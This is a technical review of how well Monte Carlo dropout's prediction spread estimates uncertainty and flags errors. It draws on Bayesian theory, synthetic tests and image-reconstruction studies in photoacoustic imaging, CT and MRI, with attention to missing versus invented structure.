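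Linear regression can be solved exactly. Suppose each observation is *y* = *wx* plus noise with standard deviation 1, the prior for *w* is a standard normal distribution, and all *N* observations are at *x* = 1. The exact standard deviation of the predicted value at *x* is then |*x*|/√(*N* + 1). With ten observations, it is 0.30 at *x* = 1 and 0.90 at *x* = 3. With 1,000 observations, these values fall to 0.03 and 0.09. At *x* = 0 the standard deviation is always zero, even though there are no observations there, because the model assumes the line passes through the origin.

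Even exact Bayesian uncertainty depends on the model's assumptions. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's thesis, makes this point about Gaussian processes, which put a distribution directly over functions. Using the common squared exponential covariance amounts to assuming that uncertainty rises far from the data. A fair test of dropout therefore has to compare its uncertainty with that from accurate inference for a similar network and prior, not only with intuition about where uncertainty should be high.

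### More data at a fixed drop rate

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved that dropout at a fixed rate can fail the second prediction. Training minimises the average loss over examples and masks, plus a penalty on the weights. Copying every example 99 times leaves the average loss unchanged, so the best weights and the dropout spread also stay the same. Exact inference would treat the copies as new observations. In the regression above, going from one observation to 100 would cut the standard deviation at *x* = 1 from 0.71 to 0.10.

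Osband and colleagues call their result "somewhat contrived", since real data sets do not consist of copies, but they trace it to a general cause: the drop rate does not depend on the data. Their concern was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and has to choose between familiar and untried actions. If the program used dropout spread to choose, it could not distinguish an action tried once from one tried many times with the same result.

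One reply to the result about copies is that it assumes a fixed penalty on the weights. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that, for a fixed prior, the Bayesian derivation requires this penalty to weaken as the data set grows.

However, weakening the penalty as data accumulate can make the spread grow instead of shrink, because a weaker penalty allows a larger weight. *Deep Insights* derives the best dropout weight for linear regression with the penalty scaled correctly. For *N* observations that average 2 at *x* = 1, the formula gives a weight of 2*N*/(*N* + 1). At a drop rate of 0.5, the spread is half the weight, so it rises from 0.50 after one observation to 0.91 after ten and nearly 1 after 1,000.

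### Learning the drop rate

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that a fixed rate is a problem. A network with a fixed rate can reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, but it needs those weights to fit the data. Their solution is to learn a separate drop rate *p* for each layer during training. Up to constants, training minimises

$$\text{average loss}+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{layers}}\left(\frac{l^2(1-p)}{2}\lVert M\rVert^2-K\,\mathcal H(p)\right)$$

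Here *M* contains the layer's weights, *K* is the number of units that dropout acts on, *l* is a constant from the prior, and 𝓗(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*) is the entropy of the random choice to keep or drop a unit. This entropy is highest at *p* = 0.5, so the last term pulls the rate towards 0.5, more strongly in larger layers, while the average loss pulls it towards zero. The formula divides the entropy term by the number of examples *N*, so the rate tends to fall as data accumulate.

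Training adjusts parameters by following the slope of the loss, but a unit that is either on or off gives no usable slope with respect to the drop rate. Gal and colleagues therefore replace the on-off choice with a number between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde z=\text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right)$$

The network draws *u* uniformly between 0 and 1 for each unit and multiplies the unit's value by 1 − *z̃*. With *t* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.2, a draw of *u* = 0.9 gives *z̃* = 0.9997, which almost completely drops the unit. A draw of *u* = 0.5 gives a *z̃* of almost zero, which keeps the unit. Only draws close to 0.8 leave the unit partly on. Because *z̃* changes smoothly with *p*, training can adjust the dropout rate *p* along with the weights.

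One test of the method used noisy points from a straight line and networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. As the training set grew from 10 to 10,000 points, the learned dropout rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the dropout spread shrank. The separate estimate of the noise's standard deviation approached the true value of 1. In a control task, balancing a pendulum on a cart, the spread also shrank as the program gathered experience. These results contradict the objection that dropout spread cannot respond to the amount of data.

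They do not show that the spread shrinks at the right speed. Osband and colleagues point out that the method comes with no guarantee about its rate of convergence or its error relative to exact inference. The one-weight regression gives an extreme example. Minimising the approximate objective in *Deep Insights* over both the weight and the drop rate gives the last column below:

| Observations | Exact standard deviation | Dropout spread, rate fixed at 0.5 | Dropout spread, learned rate |
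|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.0002 |

After ten observations, the learned drop rate is about one in 80 million, and dropout's predictions have almost no spread even though the data leave the value uncertain. A model with one weight exaggerates the problem, since dropping that weight removes the whole prediction. In the large networks of Gal and colleagues, the drop rates were still at least 0.2 after 10,000 data points. How quickly the spread shrinks therefore depends heavily on the size of the network as well as the amount of data.

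Learning the rate also had mixed effects in Gal's thesis. *Deep Insights* compared drop rates using the variational objective, which is supposed to identify the best approximation to the posterior. Under two assumed noise levels, drop rates with a better objective value also gave better predictions on test data, as measured by log-likelihood. Under a third, the objective was better with a drop rate of 0.5, although the network predicted better with no dropout.

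A more basic limitation is that each layer has one learned dropout rate for all inputs. Lowering that rate generally reduces the spread but does not make the spread larger for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. The straight-line experiment did not test this because the test points came from the same distribution as the training points.

### Gaps between clusters of data

Suppose a network's training data form two clusters with a gap between them, such as scans taken at a low and a high radiation dose. Foong and colleagues proved that a dropout network with one hidden layer cannot be more uncertain in the gap than it is at the more uncertain of the two clusters. The proof applies to ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged, when dropout is not applied to the network's inputs.

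The proof starts from the same sum of squares as the variance formula. For an input *x*, each hidden unit *i* first computes a weighted sum *aᵢ*(*x*), which changes linearly with *x*, and then applies the ReLU. With random output weights *wᵢ* and a constant *b*, the variance of the output is

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)]=\sum_i \operatorname{Var}[w_i]\,\max(0,a_i(x))^2+\operatorname{Var}[b]$$

Each squared term is flat at zero and then curves upwards, so it is convex. A straight line between any two points on a convex function's graph never runs below the graph. A sum of convex functions is also convex. If the variance is 0.01 at one cluster and 0.04 at the other, it can be at most 0.025 halfway between them, however wide the gap. A convex function can still rise beyond the outer edges of the clusters, so the theorem allows higher uncertainty there.

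Exact Bayesian linear regression also has a convex variance, so convexity alone does not prove that dropout is a poor approximation. Foong and colleagues therefore compared dropout with two references for the same kind of network: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method of sampling from the posterior, and the Gaussian process that the network approaches as its hidden layer becomes infinitely wide. On two clusters of points in a plane, the two references gave almost identical uncertainty, which was much higher in the gap between the clusters than near the data. Dropout's uncertainty was as low in the gap as it was near the data.

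They also proved that a second hidden layer removes the mathematical restriction. A network with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous prediction and any continuous, non-negative variance at the same time, but only if dropout does not act on the inputs. If it does, the variance cannot be small at two points with very different predictions, however deep the network is.

Training still did not find the better solutions. Foong and colleagues compared the reference standard deviation with the dropout spread at 300 points along a line through the two clusters. In the gap between the clusters, the reference was often about ten times larger, while near the data dropout somewhat overestimated the uncertainty. Adding layers did not help. When they started from weights that already gave high uncertainty in the gap, training removed it. They concluded that the training objective was at least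 partly responsible.

Uncertainty estimates from mean-field networks, a related approximation, improve with depth. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) tested these networks, which give each weight its own independent normal distribution instead of using dropout masks. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units showed little extra uncertainty in a gap in the training data. A network with three hidden layers showed a good deal, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This is some reason to expect deep dropout networks could do better too, but it does not show that they do.

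The importance of gaps in practice depends partly on the number of input variables. A new photograph has thousands of pixels and rarely lies directly between two training images. Foong and colleagues therefore also tried a data set with 14 inputs that describes ship propulsion. They began with 5 labelled examples, repeatedly added the example with the highest uncertainty until they had added 50, and compared the final error with that of random selection:

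| Hidden layers | Dropout, most uncertain examples | Dropout, random examples | Gaussian process, most uncertain examples | Gaussian process, random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The Gaussian process became about three times more accurate when it selected its own training examples than when they were selected at random. Dropout with one hidden layer did three times worse than random selection, and deeper networks gained little or nothing. One cause was that dropout uncertainty stayed high in clusters that had already been sampled heavily, so the network kept selecting examples from them. Osband and colleagues predicted this failure, and here it occurred on data without artificially duplicated examples.

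### Whether dropout samples from a posterior

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, argue that dropout does not approximate the original model's posterior. They used a regression problem with an exact solution. The true curve was a sum of ten bumps at known positions with random heights, which the model had to learn from noisy observations. The model had the right form and was given the correct noise level, so any poor result had to come from the approximation.

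In a single run, dropout either keeps the learned height of each bump or sets it to zero, so ten bumps give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible curves. The true curve was not among them, so dropout gave it a probability of zero. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one distribution approximates another. It was infinite from the exact posterior to the dropout distribution, but between 0.8 and 4.2 when normal distributions were used instead of dropout.

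The infinite divergence is less serious than it sounds, because any finite list of curves has an infinite divergence from a continuous posterior, even a list of a million accurate samples. The locations of dropout's 1,024 curves matter more for error detection. With two bumps of learned heights 0.8 and −0.5, dropout can produce only the height pairs (0.8, −0.5), (0.8, 0), (0, −0.5) and (0, 0). More precise data can change the two learned heights but cannot move the other three pairs closer to them. The exact posterior has one peak, which narrows as data accumulate.

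Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest instead that dropout changes the model by adding a prior belief that many weights are zero, then draws the masks from that prior without updating it with the data. This explains why copying the data leaves the spread unchanged. It also fits Gal's suggestion in *Deep Insights* that the drop rate may be part of the model rather than the approximation. Learning the drop rate partly updates the distribution of the masks, but only through one number per layer.

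Dropout spread may still be a useful warning signal, because a score can rank errors well without being a posterior standard deviation. The Bayesian objection mainly removes a theoretical reason to expect the spread to work well on unfamiliar inputs, so experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### Tests with a known answer

In synthetic tests, researchers know the true function and the noise and choose where to leave out data, so they can measure the network's error in regions with no training data. However, these tests usually involve one or two inputs and small networks, so they can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens in networks that process scans.

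Djupskås and colleagues trained dropout networks on 15, 50 or 150 points from a wavy curve, with no data between −0.5 and 0.5. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15. They also fitted a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose posterior they sampled. The 95% intervals of both widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout interval kept roughly the same width everywhere, and was sometimes narrower away from the data than near it. Increasing the noise from 0.05 to 0.2 widened the dropout interval but did not make the gap stand out.

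Their two-dimensional test resembles a case of erased structure. They placed rapid ripples inside a circle, kept all training points outside it, and trained a dropout network on 10,000 points. Inside the circle, the network's errors were large but its variance was about the same as outside. A Gaussian process trained on 500 points had a similar fit to its training data and also had no information about the ripples, but its variance was clearly higher inside the circle, reflecting the missing data.

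The comparison is somewhat uneven. The Gaussian process used a squared exponential covariance, which assumes that uncertainty rises away from data. The Bayesian network used smooth tanh units while the dropout network used ReLU units, and the drop rate stayed fixed. Djupskås and colleagues say that dropout needs further tests before anyone rejects it fully. Still, the flat interval agrees with the results of Foong and colleagues for deeper networks, who used closer comparisons. Pooling networks from different random starts restored some of the missing uncertainty. The pooled result looked most like the Bayesian ones when the networks used no dropout.

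### Confident predictions on meaningless images

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, looked for similar failures with images. They trained a variational autoencoder on handwritten digits. This kind of network compresses an image into a short code and turns codes back into images. Each code had two numbers, so they could plot the codes on a flat map. They turned points on the map back into images, passed the images to a dropout classifier, and coloured the map by mutual information.

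The dropout classifier did reasonably well close to the training digits. Farther away, the map had "holes" where the classifier was very confident although the decoded images were essentially nonsense. It confidently labelled one shapeless image as a 2. Smith and Gal suggest that dropout describes the posterior only around one of its peaks and misses other sets of weights that would fit the training digits but disagree about the nonsense images. They therefore trained several dropout networks from different random starts and pooled all their runs. Even a small ensemble had fewer holes, although Smith and Gal showed this only with pictures and did not measure the improvement.

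Another of their experiments, which blended pairs of digits in two ways, is more favourable to dropout. Averaging the pixels produces an overlay unlike any real digit, while decoding a point between the digits' two codes produces an ambiguous but plausible one. Predictive entropy was high for both kinds of blend. Mutual information rose for the overlays but stayed roughly constant for the plausible digits, as it should if it measures unfamiliarity. The difference in mutual information was again clear in a comparison of 3,000 pairs. Dropout can therefore detect some unfamiliar images but misses others, and the map of holes gives no simple rule for telling which it will miss.

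The choice of score mattered even more for adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. For one attack on photographs of cats and dogs, mutual information separated the altered images from ordinary and noisy photographs with an AUROC of 0.73. Predictive entropy had an AUROC of 0.07, far below chance, because the altered images gave more confident predictions than the ordinary ones. Smith and Gal note that these attacks search for confident predictions, which lowers the entropy. Accidental changes to an image involve no such search, so they may not cause the same reversal.

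### Larger networks and larger ensembles

The spread can also shrink because the network is large. By the variance formula, sharing the same output equally among 5,000 units instead of 50 cuts the spread from the last dropout layer to a tenth, without any new data. Learning the dropout rates can offset only part of this drop. In digit-recognition tests by Gal and colleagues, the rates outside the first layer rose with the size of the network, but the entropy term raises them no further than 0.5. Raising a rate from 0.2 to 0.5 only doubles the spread.

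Gal's *Deep Insights*, by contrast, recommends large models because they can fit the data in more ways, which leads to higher uncertainty far from the data. Both claims can be true if the extra uncertainty comes from earlier layers, which the formula for the last layer leaves out. So a user cannot assume that a larger network will have either more or less dropout spread on unfamiliar inputs.

Averaging has a similar effect on ensembles. If the predictions of individual networks vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, averages over groups of 100 networks have a standard deviation of only 0.02. The groups would therefore disagree very little, even if all the networks shared a large error. If a very large network behaves somewhat like an average of many smaller ones, several large networks could agree closely for the same reason. This would be one cause of the "epistemic uncertainty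 collapse" mentioned earlier.

### Where in the network the spread arises

Doyle's experiments on treatment effects, which the previous section used to compare dropout in different layers, also test whether the spread grows away from the data. The method relies on the law of total variance. If *Y* is the output over all masks, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{enc}}\big(\mathbb E_{\text{head}}[Y]\big)}_{\text{encoder part}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\text{enc}}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{\text{head}}(Y)\big]}_{\text{head part}}$$

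The encoder part measures how much the output changes with the encoder's mask after averaging over the heads' masks. The head part is the variance that remains, on average, when the encoder's mask stays fixed. Calculating both parts exactly would require many head masks for every encoder mask. Doyle instead used the variances from the runs with dropout in only one part of the network. On the synthetic data with strong shift, these variances added up almost exactly to the total.

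A map of those synthetic inputs showed that, within the same dropout network, encoder variance was higher where training data were sparse, while head variance was more even. Once Doyle set aside the inputs with high encoder variance, the rank correlation between head variance and error rose above 0.5 among the rest. A high total variance does not show which part caused it, so measuring the parts separately can help someone decide whether to collect data on new kinds of people or more outcomes for familiar kinds.

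As the previous section reported, disagreement among five separately trained networks tracked error better than dropout did under strong shift, but worse under moderate and mild shift. Doyle attributes dropout's advantage in the milder settings to its randomness, which persists after separate networks have converged on the same answer. Osband and colleagues criticised essentially this persistence because it stops the spread of predictions from shrinking as evidence grows, but here it kept the spread moderately useful for tracking error. The three settings also had different underlying functions, which may partly explain the change in ranking.

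On the real twins data, Doyle compared the 20% of test cases in the sparsest regions with the rest. Encoder variance was about 0.004 higher in the sparse regions, and head variance was almost unchanged. The scores detected the sparse cases with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.62, close to chance, even though encoder variance tracked error closely under the artificial shift. In this data set, dropout spread was a good guide to which predictions were wrong, but it did not reliably identify people unlike those in the training data.

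## Image reconstruction and scientific prediction: missing against invented structure

In image reconstruction, researchers can hide the true image from the network and then compare its uncertainty map with its actual errors. In the experiment most relevant to missing and invented structure, dropout spread located most of the invented veins in images of leaves but gave little or no warning of missing ones. That evidence is visual and comes from one small study. Other experiments measured the link between spread and error, with mixed results, but those discussed here do not report separate figures for erased and invented structure.

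### Veins in photoacoustic images

Godefroy, Arnal and Bossy carried out the leaf experiment in *Compensating for visibility artefacts in photoacoustic imaging with a deep learning approach*. An ultrasound probe records the sound waves that a laser pulse sets off in the object. Because the probe sits on one side, it picks up very little from veins that run steeply towards it, typically at more than about 45 degrees. It also misses the insides of thick veins. A network that reconstructs the complete image has to fill these gaps from what it has learned about leaves.

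The researchers inked the veins of leaf skeletons, which branch much like blood vessels, and photographed them to get the true images. They used 500 pairs of scans and photographs from two leaves for training, another 93 pairs from the same leaves for validation, and 15 pairs from two other leaves for testing. They trained a U-Net, a network that compresses an image and expands it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. Training minimised squared error with a dropout rate of 50%. They kept the same rate at prediction time and used 20 runs.

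The reconstructions were much better than conventional ones, with a structural similarity of 0.76 instead of 0.38. But some steep veins were still missing, and some veins appeared where the leaf had none. Many errors occurred where the researchers had cut away the smallest veins by hand, leaving short stubs that the network tended to lengthen until they joined other veins.

In the test image mentioned earlier, the spread was high at both the partly recovered vein and a vein that the network had drawn curved instead of straight. Godefroy and colleagues report that the map helped to locate most invented structures. The spread also stayed low where the reconstruction was correct, so false alarms were rare. They write in their introduction that the map provides no information about missing structures, but in their discussion they say only that the method is "less efficient" at capturing them.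 They compared the maps by eye and gave no counts, so the study does not show how many missing veins the map failed to flag.

They also made an uncertainty map with dropout off, by scanning the same sample 50 times and measuring how much the reconstruction changed with the noise in the measurements. Uncertainty was high in the same places as on the dropout map, which suggests that both maps show where the network's output is unstable. Repeating the scan would therefore not help reveal a vein that sends almost no signal to the probe and that the network leaves out every time.

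### Missing information and low spread

Godefroy and colleagues attribute the weak warnings to a lack of information in the data about the missing veins. This explanation is probably right but incomplete, because missing information ought to make a prediction more uncertain. Whether it does depends on what the network outputs when the data are ambiguous.

Suppose the measurements at one spot look the same whether or not a vein of brightness 1 is there, and that 10% of the training images with such measurements contain the vein. A network that minimises squared error learns to output the average, 0.1. At another spot, 90% of the training images contain the vein, so the network outputs 0.9. If the spread is half the output, as in the earlier examples of the variance formula, the rare mistakes at the two spots compare as follows:

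| Training images with a vein | Output | Mistake | Error | Standard deviation of true brightness | Dropout spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | Real vein missing | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.9 | Vein invented | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

The errors are equally large and the data equally ambiguous, but the spread is nine times higher for the invented vein. A network with a second output for the noise could learn the value 0.3 at both spots. Godefroy and colleagues tried deep ensembles and another form of dropout, which both required a different loss function. They found that MC dropout gave better average images, but did not report whether the alternatives located missing veins better.

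The example does not explain why their correctly reconstructed veins had low spread, since the same formula would also give a real vein with an output of 0.9 a spread of 0.45. The spread was probably low because dropout also acted in earlier layers, so different masks could join up the stubs in different ways while agreeing on veins that the probe had recorded clearly. This would make invented veins stand out, but would not help reveal a vein that no mask produces.

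How much dropout runs vary where data are missing also depends on the form of the output. In *Measuring Uncertainty in Shape Completion to Improve Grasp Quality* (2025), a network completed the three-dimensional shape of an object from points on its visible side. The dropout spread ranged from 2 to 6 millimetres and was usually highest on the far side, where the data were missing, though this does not by itself show that the far side was less accurate. A network that outputs a set of points has to place them somewhere, so the position of the hidden surface can vary between runs, whereas a network that outputs brightness can leave the same region dark in every run.

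### Artefacts in CT scans

Oala, Heiß and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting failure modes in image reconstructions with interval neural network uncertainty*, tested MC dropout on three kinds of error in CT and compared it with a method of their own. Their interval network starts from a trained network and replaces the fixed weights with ranges around them. Passing these ranges through the layers gives a lower bound *L* and an upper bound *U* for each pixel, and the distance between the bounds is the uncertainty. For a pixel with true value *x*, training minimises

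$$\max(x-U,\,0)^2+\max(L-x,\,0)^2+\beta\,(U-L)$$

If the bounds are 0.2 and 0.5 and the true value is 0.8, the miss adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the loss. The last term keeps the bounds from becoming very wide. Training therefore widens the interval where the original network makes large errors on the training images. Nothing in MC dropout's training compares the spread with the error.

The scans lacked a 30-degree wedge of viewing angles, which mainly damages vertical edges. Oala and colleagues trained a U-Net on eight patients and tested it on 330 slices from one other patient, using 128 dropout runs. They also tested a network that outputs a variance for each pixel directly.

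For ordinary reconstruction errors, they divided the correlation between uncertainty and absolute error by the mean squared error, so the scores in the first row below are not correlations. In the adversarial test, they changed the input almost imperceptibly to make the network darken a 50-by-50-pixel square, then correlated the change in uncertainty with the change in the reconstruction. For the atypical artefact, they added the silhouette of a dove to each image and correlated the change in uncertainty with the dove's location.

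| Test | MC dropout | Interval network | Direct variance output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors (correlation divided by squared error) | 2,170 | 2,211 | 190 |
| Adversarial artefact (correlation) | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Atypical artefact (correlation) | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

MC dropout and the interval network did about equally well on ordinary errors, as the difference between them was far smaller than the variation between repeats of the experiment. The direct variance output scored low largely because its reconstructions were poorer, with a squared error about nine times higher. On both artefacts, dropout's correlation was half that of the interval network.

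Even the higher correlations do not establish that the uncertainty map would have warned a radiologist. Oala and colleagues used the absolute change in uncertainty between two maps, so a pixel whose spread drops from 0.10 to 0.02 scores the same as one whose spread rises from 0.10 to 0.18. In the adversarial test the network darkened part of the image, which is close to an erasure, and the variance formula gives some reason to expect the spread to fall there. If it did, a radiologist, who would see only the second map, would find unusually low uncertainty over the damage. The dove test has a different weakness, because it compares uncertainty with where the dove is rather than with how badly the network reconstructed it.

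The interval network's bounds can be uneven around the prediction, which could help distinguish missing from invented structure. If a pixel has a predicted value of 0.3 and bounds of 0.25 and 0.80, most of the interval lies above the prediction, which suggests that the true value is higher and that structure may be missing. A standard deviation across dropout runs doesn't indicate whether the true value is higher or lower. In the tests, the true value fell in the larger part of the interval more often than chance, but Oala and colleagues did not test this on missing structures specifically.

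Other methods trained to predict a range can also flag invented structure. *QUTCC* (2025) shows an MRI scan in which two networks that estimate quantiles, such as the value a pixel should exceed 95% of the time, invented the same feature and gave high uncertainty there. One example is little evidence of reliability, but it is the same kind of success that dropout had with the leaf veins.

### Errors that the measurements cannot reveal

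An error map shows every difference between a reconstruction and the true image, whatever its cause. In *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction*, Bhadra and colleagues isolate the differences that come from the reconstruction method's assumptions about what images look like. They use the scanner's null space, the set of changes to an image that leave the measurements the same.

Suppose a scanner records only the sum of two neighbouring pixels. If their true values are 3 and 1, it records 4, as it would for 2 and 2 or for 1 and 3. The measurement alone supports the image (2, 2). The remaining part of the true image, (1, −1), lies in the null space because it adds nothing to the sum. In general, any image *θ* splits in this way:

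$$\theta=\theta_{\text{meas}}+\theta_{\text{null}}$$

The null-space hallucination map is the difference between the null part of the reconstruction and the null part of the true image. The map is set to zero at any pixel where the reconstruction's null part is exactly zero. For the two pixels, this gives:

| Reconstruction | Null part | Error | Hallucination map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (−1, 1) | (−2, 2) | (−2, 2) |
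| (2.5, 1.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (4, 2) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The reconstruction (1, 3) fits the measurement perfectly but puts the bright pixel in the wrong place. The reconstruction (4, 2) has the right difference between the pixels but does not fit the measurement, so its error is not a null-space hallucination. The reconstruction (2, 2) completely erases the difference between the pixels, yet its hallucination map is empty. Bhadra and colleagues chose this rule so that an image made without prior assumptions would have no hallucinations, and they note that such an image can still contain artefacts. Their map therefore covers invented structure and partial erasure but not complete erasure.

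They tested the idea on simulated MRI scans with about a third of the usual measurements. Here the null space consists of the spatial frequencies the scanner did not record. A U-Net trained on 2,500 images of adult brains had little null-space error on 69 new images of adults. On 69 images of children with epilepsy, taken with different scanners, this error rose to about the level of two methods that use no training images, and false structures appeared. The ordinary error maps often highlighted different places from the null-space error maps, because they also included errors from noise and from distortions in the simulated measurements.

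Bhadra and colleagues did not use dropout, and they left classifying structures as missing or invented to later work. Their map also requires the true image, so it can be used to test an uncertainty method but not to replace one in a hospital. It would be a demanding test of dropout, because all the masks of a network trained on adult brains rely on the same learned assumptions, and the runs could plausibly agree on a wrong null part when the patient is a child.

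### Whole images and single pixels

The most favourable numbers for dropout come from Mi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression*, who tested it on ordinary photographs. One task was super-resolution, which turns a small, blurred image into a larger, sharper one. They used a standard set of 14 photographs and two networks with similar designs. SRresnet minimises squared error, while SRGAN is also trained to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real photographs. The other task was to estimate the distance to each point in a photograph of a room. They correlated the variance across runs with the absolute error of the average prediction:

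| Task and network | Whole images | Patches | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-resolution, SRGAN | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Super-resolution, SRresnet | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Distance estimation | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

With SRGAN, an image's average dropout variance predicted its average error very well. Eight separately trained networks did worse, scoring 0.69 for whole images and 0.33 for pixels. A user looking for the worst reconstructions could therefore get a useful ranking from dropout without training more networks.

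Results may be weaker in practice. The correlation for whole images was measured on 14 photographs, and it fell to 0.51 with a different network. Mi and colleagues also report results for the best of several drop rates and positions, which a user could not identify this way without the true images. Even for SRGAN, the correlation within images was far weaker, so a doctor might not be able to tell from a similar score which vessel in a scan to doubt.

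Li and Liu (2021), in *3D High-Quality Magnetic Resonance Image Restoration in Clinics Using Deep Learning*, proposed a medical use for whole-image uncertainty scores. They fitted curves relating epistemic uncertainty to two standard measures of image quality, so that a hospital could estimate the quality of a sharpened MRI scan without a true image for comparison. Their uncertainty estimates came from evidential regression, in which the network outputs the parameters of a distribution in a single run, rather than from dropout. They fitted the curves to scans from one model of scanner, and the curves would overestimate quality if a distribution shift made uncertainty fall as damage increased.

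### Detail that the spread ignored

The distance estimates for one photograph, of a room full of chairs and desks, illustrate the low correlations. The dropout variance was low over the furniture, where there was a lot of detail to get wrong, and high only in the upper half of the image, where the distances were large.

The variance formula explains this pattern well. The network's only dropout layer came just before its last layer, so the spread of its predictions should grow with the predicted value. If both predictions had the same number of equal contributions, a wall five metres away would have five times the spread of a chair one metre away, however hard each was to measure. Mi and colleagues also blame the position of the dropout layer. When they applied dropout in a middle layer instead, without retraining the network, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.68 for whole images and from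 0.13 to 0.28 for pixels. Much of the failure was therefore due to where dropout was applied, as Doyle's experiments would suggest.

Mi and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for using variance as a guide to error. Let *Z* be the output of a random run, *Y* the true value, and *C* the error of the average prediction. For any error size *t* greater than *C*,

$$P\big(|Z-Y|\ge t\big)\le\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Z)}{(t-C)^2}$$

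A small variance thus makes it unlikely that a run is wrong by much more than *C*, but the bound does not limit *C* itself. For the missing vein in the earlier example, *C* is 0.9 and the variance is 0.05² = 0.0025. The formula implies that at most about 6% of runs can be wrong by 1.1 or more, but the average prediction is already wrong by 0.9. Mi and colleagues recommend dropout settings that barely reduce accuracy, because these keep dropout from increasing *C*. Such settings cannot remove an error that the network makes even without dropout.

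### Ambiguous data in astronomy and physics

Dropout spread can also fail to track error when most of the error comes from ambiguity in the data. *Predicting the Kinematics of the Cold Circumgalactic Medium from its Morphology* (2026) describes a network that uses images of the gas around galaxies to estimate how the gas is moving. The standard deviation across dropout runs had no significant correlation with the network's errors. The paper attributes this to large aleatoric uncertainty, which the spread does not measure.

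This can happen even if dropout measures epistemic uncertainty perfectly. Suppose ambiguity in the data adds an error with a standard deviation of 1 at every pixel, and the epistemic standard deviation is 0.1 at one pixel and 0.2 at another. The expected squared errors are 1 + 0.01 = 1.01 and 1 + 0.04 = 1.04, so doubling the spread raises the expected squared error by only 3%. The missing correlation is therefore weak evidence against dropout as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, although it does show that the spread was no use for finding the wrong velocities.

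*Machine learning methods for spectroscopic information recovery under ultrafast photon pileup* (2026) reports that intervals from 200 dropout runs, placed around a network's estimates of a signal fraction, contained the true value less often than they should have. Pileup occurs when photons reach a detector too close together to be separated. The study notes that dropout leaves out aleatoric uncertainty, which would make the intervals too narrow. Multiplying every spread by the same number could correct the average coverage but would not change how the estimates rank by uncertainty.

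### Coarse structure and fine detail

A single uncertainty map can track overall error well without showing what kind of detail is wrong. Jadhav and French (2026), in *Interpretable Orthogonal Latent Diffusion with Scale-Selective Uncertainty for Medical Image Super-Resolution*, examined this in brain MRI. Instead of dropout, they used a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, so each run produces a different plausible image.

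They divided the images into small patches and described each patch as a mixture of 128 patterns learned from training images. The ten patterns that accounted for the most variation formed the coarse part of the image, and the rest formed the fine part. From 100 runs per scan, they calculated the spread of each part and compared it with the error in each part on 200 test images:

| | Correlation with coarse error | Correlation with fine error |
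|---|---|---|
| Coarse spread | 0.757 | 0.396 |
| Fine spread | 0.425 | 0.857 |

The total spread had a correlation of 0.900 with the total error, but a reader could not tell from that figure alone how much of the warning applied to broad anatomy and how much to small details.

The total spread also did not separate null-space errors from others. Its AUROC was 0.883 for finding large errors in the null space and 0.880 for finding large errors in the measured part. Jadhav and French therefore designed a score that is high where the fine spread *U*<sub>f</sub> is large both in itself and compared with the coarse spread *U*<sub>c</sub>:

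$$H=\frac{U_f^2}{U_c+U_f}$$

The score had an AUROC of 0.919 for null-space errors and 0.853 for other errors. It gives less weight to places where the whole structure is uncertain. For example, a location with a fine spread of 0.2 scores 0.13 if its coarse spread is 0.1, but 0.05 if its coarse spread is 0.6.

The closest test to an erasure added five small edges or blobs to each image before lowering its resolution. The total spread located these details with an AUROC of 0.877, and the new score with 0.926. This is more encouraging than the result for missing leaf veins, but the low-resolution scans probably kept blurred traces of the added details, whereas the steep veins sent almost no signal to the probe.

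The type of model may matter too. In the earlier example, 10% of the training images contained a vein that the measurements could not reveal. A network that minimises squared error outputs 0.1 in every run, apart from variation caused by the dropout mask. A diffusion model that had learned the right probabilities would draw the vein at full brightness in about ten runs out of 100, giving a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard deviation would also be 0.3 if 90% of the images contained the vein. The model's spread could therefore be equally useful for detecting missing and invented veins, although a model that had learned the wrong probabilities would not have this advantage.

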